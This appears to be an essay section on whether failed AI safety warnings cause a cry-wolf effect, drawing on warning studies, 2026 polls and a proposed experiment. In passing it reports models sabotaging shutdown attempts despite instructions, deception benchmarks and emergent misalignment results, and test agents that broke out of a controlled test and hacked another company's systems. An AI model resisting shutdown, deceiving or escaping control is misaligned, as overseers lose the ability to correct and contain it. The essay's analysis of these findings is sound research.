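Researchers have studied failed warnings more directly from the warner's point of view. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters because they expect blame if nothing happens. They fear being seen as alarmists who wasted society's money.

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. A $10 billion vaccine program would prevent all the harm, and without it the virus would kill millions. Half the participants imagined that the public would know who gave the warning, and the other half imagined that they would stay anonymous. On a seven-point scale, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group.

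The warning is worth giving by the response threshold. A 5% chance of needing the vaccine justifies spending $10 billion if the vaccine would prevent at least $200 billion of harm. Preventing two million deaths would be enough if each life is valued at $100,000 or more, even ignoring the economic damage.

The next studies compared unlikely disasters with likely ones. For example, 539 Americans imagined warning of a storm. Some were told it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and the others a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected number of deaths was about the same. Participants said they were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously when the storm was unlikely (3.67 against 3.24). Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity with both kinds of storm.

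People with more responsibility reacted similarly. Among 498 elected local officials in the United States, the preference for anonymity was 0.27 points stronger on a five-point scale when they imagined warning of an unlikely but large loss of revenue. Caviola and colleagues also asked 500 AI researchers to imagine warning of risks from advanced AI. The researchers worried more about criticism when the risk was severe but unlikely than when it was moderate but likely (3.56 versus 2.96), although both risks were equally important to prepare for.

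The storms show why a forecaster's record can be a poor guide to the value of her warnings. Suppose that one forecaster warns only of storms like the unlikely one and another only of storms like the likely one. The first has a PPV of 0.01 and the second 0.99, but heeding a warning from either saves about a million lives on average. Listeners who scaled their attention to the PPV would ignore the first forecaster and lose about as many lives on average as if they had ignored the second.

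Experts who are reluctant to warn can also look more reliable than those who warn freely, just as the strict alarm in the chemical plant did. Suppose that experts know of ten dangers with a 50% chance of occurring and a hundred with a 1% chance. If they warn of all of them, about six of the 110 warnings will come true, a PPV of about 5%. If they warn only of the ten likelier dangers, the PPV rises to 50%, but on average one disaster in six will come without a warning, and it might be the worst of the six.

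These decisions were imagined, so nobody actually paid a quarter of their income or faced a hostile newspaper. Real blame might deter people more than imagined blame, but real danger might also make them braver.

### Remedies for reluctance

As a remedy, Caviola and colleagues emphasize a system that lets experts warn anonymously. Participants used anonymity when the researchers offered it, but in the first study the researchers also told them that decision-makers would take the warning seriously whether or not it was anonymous. Outside the experiment, anonymity may well make a warning easier to dismiss. Listeners also couldn't keep a separate record for each expert, so they would have to judge the whole system by its pooled record. A careless contributor could then reduce trust in careful ones, as one unreliable gauge reduced trust in the others in the drone experiment.

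Other studies found that people are more willing to warn when others already have and when there is objective evidence of the danger. Someone who warns of an asteroid that anyone can see through a telescope risks little blame, because nobody has to rely on her judgment. In a simulation, a few people who were unusually confident or willing to accept the reputational risk could start a cascade of warnings.

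A cascade of warnings can mislead listeners. If one expert's warning prompts nine others to speak up, their warnings are partly copies of hers, and an audience that counts ten independent warnings will overestimate the danger. If nothing happens, the audience may also count ten false alarms instead of one.

### How audiences judge a warner who was wrong

Most of the ten studies measured how willing people were to give a warning, or what they feared about giving one. Studies 8 and 9 measured how others judge a warner after the danger fails to occur.

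In Study 8, people considered a decision to warn less justified when the danger didn't occur than when it did. Judges and lawyers, who often have to assess decisions made under uncertainty, showed the same tendency. Psychologists call this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew at the time.

Listeners who are unsure how good a warner's estimates are can reasonably change their opinion of her after seeing the outcome, but for unlikely dangers the change should be very small. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a disaster at 5%, and a listener thinks it equally likely that she is right or that she is alarmist and the true chance is 0.1%. If the disaster doesn't happen, the listener's probability that she is right should fall only from 50% to about 49%.

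Study 9 tested a remedy, which was for the warner to say how likely the danger was. When the danger did not occur, people found a warner who had done this more trustworthy and less to blame than one who hadn't. Research on speakers in general has had similar results. According to the abstract of *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023), earlier work found that a false claim damages a confident speaker's reputation more than an unconfident one's, and listeners consider whether a speaker's confidence matches her accuracy.

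Stating a low probability protects the warner's reputation, but it may also reduce the response, as it did in the salting game when the chance of freezing was about 20%. An AI researcher who says there is a 5% chance of disaster may persuade few people to prepare. If she also explains what preparing would involve and what it would prevent, listeners can at least see why a 5% chance might be enough to justify preparing.

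Neither study shows a cry-wolf effect, because neither is known to have given participants a second warning. People may blame a forecaster for an unnecessary evacuation and still leave at the next warning, as the hurricane research suggests, or they may forgive the forecaster but stay home the next time.

### The missing experiment

Searches of PubMed, the web and preprints posted since 2025 found no experiment that varies the share of past AI warnings that came true and then measures how people respond to a new one. The searches covered AI risk messages, AI incidents and blame of people who warn, but not failed predictions about the climate, pandemics or the end of the world, so similar experiments may exist in those fields.

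The nearest equivalent is the British game with seasonal forecasts, in which players responded slightly less to a new warning after a history of too many. The players lost points when a forecast was wrong, whereas most people who hear about an AI finding lose nothing whether it proves right or wrong.

Researchers could test the effect of failed warnings directly by telling some readers that three of a research group's last ten warnings about AI had come true, telling others that seven had, and then showing everyone the same new finding. If they invented the record, it would be the only difference between the groups, but they would have to tell participants afterwards that it was false. Using real warnings would avoid the deception, but people disagree about which of those came true, and many had no date by which anyone could check them.

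Such a test would also rely on a description of the record, which may change what people say more than what they do, as it did in the phishing experiment. To reproduce what an operator learns from an alarm, researchers would have to follow the same people over months as warnings came true or didn't, and note what they did after each warning.

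## Whether the laboratory pattern carries over to audiences of AI safety findings

Until someone runs an experiment that varies the record of past AI warnings, the best we can do is ask how similar a person reading about an AI finding is to a student watching a red warning light in a laboratory. The table compares the two, using the chemical plant experiments for the laboratory side.

| Feature | Alarm in the chemical plant | AI safety finding |
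|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 42 to 72 alarms per 100 containers | perhaps a few widely reported findings a year |
| Feedback | a buzzer after each error during training | months or years later, if ever, and often disputed |
| Sources | one device | AI companies, universities, nonprofits, former employees, journalists |
| Who pays for a response | the student, in points and time | mostly companies and taxpayers, while the reader spends a few minutes |
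| Checking | impossible in one experiment, 8 or 14 seconds in others, always conclusive | possible for specialists if the methods are public, rarely for anyone else |
| Stakes | four points per error | from a security breach to, on some forecasts, human extinction |

In theory, how much people give up by responding to a warning should strongly affect whether they respond. The student gave up points whenever she answered a false alarm, so she had a reason to stop. Someone who reads about a misbehaving AI gives up a few minutes, and she loses nothing by telling a pollster that she favors regulation. Her response threshold is therefore very low, and even a poor record of warnings gives her little reason to stop listening. A legislator who backs an unpopular rule, or an executive who delays a product, gives up much more. If there is a cry-wolf effect, I expect it to be stronger among people who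 have to act on warnings than among people who only have to read them.

A more basic difference from alarms is that many AI findings report what a system did in a test and don't predict an event, so nobody can later mark them true or false. The most anyone can check is whether other researchers see the same behavior and explain it the same way.

### Reasons to expect a cry-wolf effect

People keep rough records of who warned them and what happened, even when nobody gives them a score. Jones (2026) does this in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull The Plug. He lists warnings of mass job losses, "unimaginable risks" and losing control over AI, and writes that none of it has happened. He adds Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's Metaverse, and Elon Musk's forecast of a man on Mars.

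Jones combines several people's forecasts in one tally, and includes promises as well as warnings. The participants who monitored two gauges in the drone simulation also seemed to keep a single record for both. Gates's mistake about email is very weak evidence about whether a safety researcher at Anthropic is right, but it worsens the record of "tech bros" as a group.

Distrust can spread further when people group warnings by who tends to raise them. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, reports that on September 14, 2026, Donald Trump called the fear that AI will destroy humanity a hoax and compared it to the Russia investigation, his two impeachments and warnings about climate change. The next day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said "we've all seen this movie before". According to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses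 Legitimate AI Concerns*, he described a pattern in which the media get worked up and everybody says we will be dead in ten years.

That is a cry-wolf argument, but it isn't evidence of a cry-wolf effect. A politician who opposes regulation for other reasons can cite past false alarms, and his supporters may accept the argument because they already agree with him. Evidence of an effect would have to show that people who remember more failed warnings respond less because of them.

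Most people also can't check the findings. *The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem*, a personal essay, argues that AI companies imply extraordinary danger while controlling the evidence, its timing and its interpretation, so the public gets a warning but no neutral way to test it. This resembles the first plant experiment, where students could not look inside the containers and many ended up ignoring the alarm.

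People who can't check a warning may judge the warner's motives instead, but the same facts can support opposite conclusions. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and took this as a sign that something was wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* takes it as a sign that the leaders are sincere, since inviting a slowdown would be a very stupid way to boost share prices. It adds that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 10% or more.

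These points answer the charge of dishonesty, but sincere people can be wrong, and a cry-wolf effect can occur when honest mistakes cause enough false alarms that people stop responding.

### Reasons to expect a weaker effect

People should be slow to draw conclusions from a small number of warnings. Suppose a research group puts the chance of disaster at 5% each time it warns, while a skeptic puts it at 1%. A run of 20 warnings without a disaster would have an 82% chance of happening if the skeptic is right and a 36% chance if the group is right, so it would favor the skeptic only modestly. A run of 60 would be about 12 times as likely on the skeptic's view as on the group's, but at a few warnings a year, reaching 60 would take more than a decade.

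But people don't wait for 60 trials before they react. Breznitz's volunteers reacted to a single cancelled shock, and players in the British forecast game reacted to nine seasons of forecasts. So audiences may discount AI warnings heavily, even though the lack of trials is a good reason not to.

People also disagree on how to score the warnings. Suppose a laboratory publishes ten findings. In two, the model turns out to have misunderstood its instructions. In seven, the behavior is real, but nobody sees it outside a test. In the last, the same behavior later appears in ordinary use. A researcher might call eight of the ten sound, while a newspaper reader might count only one. Their perceived PPVs would be 0.8 and 0.1, so the same record could raise one person's attention and lower another's.

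Warnings of human extinction are a special case because no one would survive to see one come true, so their record will look poor whether or not the probabilities were right.

Political loyalty may matter more than how accurate past warnings have been. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same warnings and incidents, so if people simply tracked the warnings' accuracy, the two groups should have moved in roughly the same direction. However, they may have heard different accounts of what happened and so judged the warnings' accuracy differently.

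The last reason concerns experts, who can check a finding by reading the paper's methods. In the plant, neglect nearly vanished once students could check a container. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) did this kind of checking for AI findings in *Position*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. They reviewed studies that describe AI failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation, and argue that many need stronger evidence for their claims.

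One study had reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, even when told to allow it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced much of this behavior to ambiguous instructions and to the models' incentive to finish the task. Gupta and colleagues audited a set of test questions meant to measure deception by models. Its creators had claimed 97% agreement with human judges, but the audit found that 18% of the scenarios lacked the facts a judge would need to tell whether the model had deceived anyone.

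Gupta and colleagues ran experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly in general. Researchers usually have another AI model score the answers. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different cutoffs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They then trained a small model on odd but harmless material, such as unpopular tastes in art. About 6% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, so a model may score a few percent without any harmful training.

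Gupta and colleagues mostly read the findings they examined more cautiously, without dismissing them. For example, they note that behavior that looks deceptive might be role-play. An expert who reads this needn't ignore the next paper, because she can examine it too.

I don't think this settles the question, even for experts. The plant students needed eight seconds and always got a clear answer, whereas reproducing an AI experiment can take weeks and may give an ambiguous result such as "weaker than claimed". The students also went back to ignoring the least reliable alarm when given a third task. Evaluators of AI models have a similar problem. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes them as squeezed by the pace of development and soaring computing costs. Gupta and colleagues worry that weak evidence will harm the AI safety community's credibility, so they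 seem to expect people to discount its findings somewhat.

### Has anyone cried wolf yet?

People in AI safety argue about this on their own forums. Defenders say critics rarely cite a specific prediction that has failed. In 2023, for example, Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, a forecast that can't fail before 2043. Defenders also say critics confuse calls for regulation with predictions, when someone who wants a rule to guard against a 5% risk does not expect the disaster to happen.

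Other forum writers concede more. Some groups now look alarmist because they proposed strict rules for AI models smaller than ones companies had already released. Some social media accounts have spread frightening results without mentioning that researchers had set up the situation. Even some defenders think the charge will be fair if no AI capable of overpowering humanity appears within about ten years.

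They disagree about what to do. One side wants every forecast to state its uncertainty, because confident forecasts will damage credibility more when they fail. The other side replies that urgent political action is very hard to get if all communication is hedged, and that sounding too confident damages credibility mainly with technical experts, who matter less now than the public and policymakers. Some also point out that campaigners against nuclear war and climate change have kept the public's attention for decades without their worst scenarios coming true. These examples are reasonable evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect, but they leave out any movements that warned for decades and lost their audience.

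The best-known reply is that a stated 5% risk is not refuted when nothing happens. A commenter on *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* distinguished two boys. One says every day that there is a 5% chance of a wolf that evening, and villagers who panic have misunderstood him. The other cries "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance is above 5%, and villagers will tune him out as they do car alarms. The commenter thought AI risk was more like a village full of boys who each give a different chance that a wolf will come at some point.

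I think the reply is correct but a bit too convenient. If no single outcome can refute a 5% warning, none can expose a person who says 5% when the truth is 0.1%. A listener needs many forecasts to tell an accurate forecaster from one who overstates the risk, which is why some people on these sites want to collect each forecaster's predictions and score them properly. Forecasts of smaller events with dates, such as when an AI will first manage a particular kind of cyberattack, could be scored much sooner than forecasts of extinction.

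### Attention after the breaches of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. The incident was close to a true alarm for warnings that AI systems might evade human control. If audiences scale their attention to the track record of such warnings, attention to them should have risen afterward.

In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. The figure was 43% when YouGov (2023) asked again that November, and 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs. The fall is consistent with a cry-wolf effect, since 2023 was full of warnings and no disaster followed, but it could also mean that the topic had left the news. A later YouGov poll in 2025 found concern growing again, although no disaster had borne out the warnings.

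Two polls from the months just before the breach give a baseline. A Pew Research Center survey from late June found Americans more concerned about AI than in earlier years (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on June 3. In that poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without naming AI, which leaves about 2% who did both.

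A voter who thinks extinction is likely and that her vote won't prevent it has no reason to make it her top issue, even though the loss could hardly be larger.

The clearest comparison after the breach comes from two Reuters/Ipsos polls. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society in a poll that ended on September 20, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the question was first used in March. However, both polls came after July, and the three-point change is no bigger than a single poll's margin of error. The question was also about AI's effects, not whether people warning about it deserve attention.

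Other polls found high concern but have no comparable figure from the spring. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards. The pollsters used different questions, so the difference between that 73% and the 27% from June doesn't measure the effect of the breach.

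The party divide varies by question. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey of 2,064 adults that grouped respondents by their 2024 vote. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) compares Democrats with Republicans, as does The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which covers a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post.

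| Source | Date | View | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blaze Media | September 13–15 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% |
| Blaze Media | September 13–15 | AI development should pause | 58% | 44% |
| YouGov | September 18–21 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| The Pulse of NH | October | high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |

In the October poll, 73% of respondents, including majorities in both parties, saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems. Only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. AI hacking had just happened, so people may have updated their view of that danger while still judging the others by party loyalty. I find this plausible, but people probably feared hacking before July too, and the poll can't show how much that fear grew afterwards.

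Politicians eventually paid more attention. According to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*, leaders of both parties promised in September to look at the dangers, and members of both supported an AI Kill Switch Act. Its backers say it would ensure that humans can turn off any AI system. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. But Reuters reported that little federal action had followed, and the House was in recess until November. Trump met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

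Most of this came two months after the breach. In between, an Anthropic researcher had resigned publicly, a colleague had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%, and the heads of the leading companies had called for a slower pace. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* says politicians used the researchers' warnings to call for hearings and pauses. Perhaps people took those warnings seriously because the breach had made them believable. They may also have done so because rich executives were asking for their own industry to slow down, which would have been news even without the breach.

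The November 3 election also took place amid local anger over data centers. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that voters' top priorities in late October were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

Big Technology writes that both the warnings and the conspiracy theories about them grew louder after the breach. Jones published his list of unfulfilled warnings on October 8, nearly three months after an AI had escaped a test, so one true alarm evidently didn't convince everyone to trust the warnings.

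The breach also differed from any true alarm in the laboratory because a company that warns about AI had caused it. A true alarm normally makes its source more credible, but it may not when the source caused the danger. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year, with the largest drop by party among Republicans, from 41% to 35%. If an incident lowers public trust in AI companies, people may become more convinced of the danger while doubting the companies best placed to describe it.

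I suspect the events of July raised attention, mostly through the September warnings that followed. But no pollster seems to have asked the same people, before and after, how seriously they took earlier warnings, so the summer of 2026 is weak evidence either way.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could do much better by randomizing the track record participants see. They would invent a research group and show each participant its last ten findings one at a time, revealing after each whether an independent team had confirmed it. The team would have confirmed one of the ten findings for a third of participants, three for another third, and seven for the rest. Participants would experience the record instead of reading a percentage. In the phishing experiment, reading a percentage changed ratings but not behavior.

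"Confirmed" would need one fixed meaning, for instance that the team saw the same behavior and ruled out confused instructions as the cause. Otherwise each participant would apply her own standard.

Everyone would then see headlines for ten new findings from the same group and choose which full reports to open. A randomly chosen half of the participants could also open a short review by outside experts to check a finding. Separately, reading a report would take one minute for a random half of the participants and five minutes for the others, with no extra pay. Afterwards, all of them would rate policies such as mandatory incident reporting, and could give up part of their payment to fund independent testing.

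The table shows the share of new reports people would open under three simple theories, assuming everyone has a threshold of 5% when a report takes one minute and 40% when it takes five.

| Past findings confirmed | Matching, short or long reports | Threshold, short reports | Threshold, long reports | No effect of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
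| 7 of 10 | 70% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The 50% is arbitrary. Under the last theory, any figure would work as long as it was the same in every row. The figure could also differ between short and long reports, because people can dislike long reports without caring about the record.

Making reports longer would distinguish matching from a threshold. A matcher responds only to the record, so she would open three reports in ten whatever their length. Someone with a threshold would open fewer when each one took longer, and the number of people who stopped opening them would depend on the record.

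As in the plant, the group average could look like matching even if each person followed a threshold, so each participant needs to see ten new findings rather than one. Given a record of three in ten, a matcher would open about three of the ten reports, while someone with a threshold would open nearly all or nearly none.

If the laboratory results on checking carry over, the gap between a record of one in ten and a record of three in ten should be smaller among participants who can read the outside review. If it isn't, being able to check doesn't protect AI findings the way it protected the plant's alarms.

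A good record could raise attention for reasons other than credibility. Someone who sees seven of ten alarming findings confirmed may decide that AI is dangerous and then read anything on the subject. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding a few findings from a second group with no record. If participants shown a good record for the first group also open more of the second group's findings, they have learned about AI and not just about the first group. Participants shown a poor record may open fewer of the second group's findings because their distrust of the first group has extended to the second.

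The experiment would need about 4,600 people, if each made only one yes-or-no choice, to have an 80% chance of detecting a record effect that differed by ten percentage points between short and long reports. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than twice that many for their study of headlines.

Politicians and AI researchers are harder to recruit, although Caviola and colleagues got about 500 of each to answer questions about warnings. If 500 people were split evenly among the three records and each made one choice, a study could reliably detect a difference of about 15 percentage points between the best and worst records. It would probably miss an effect as small as the one in the British forecast game.
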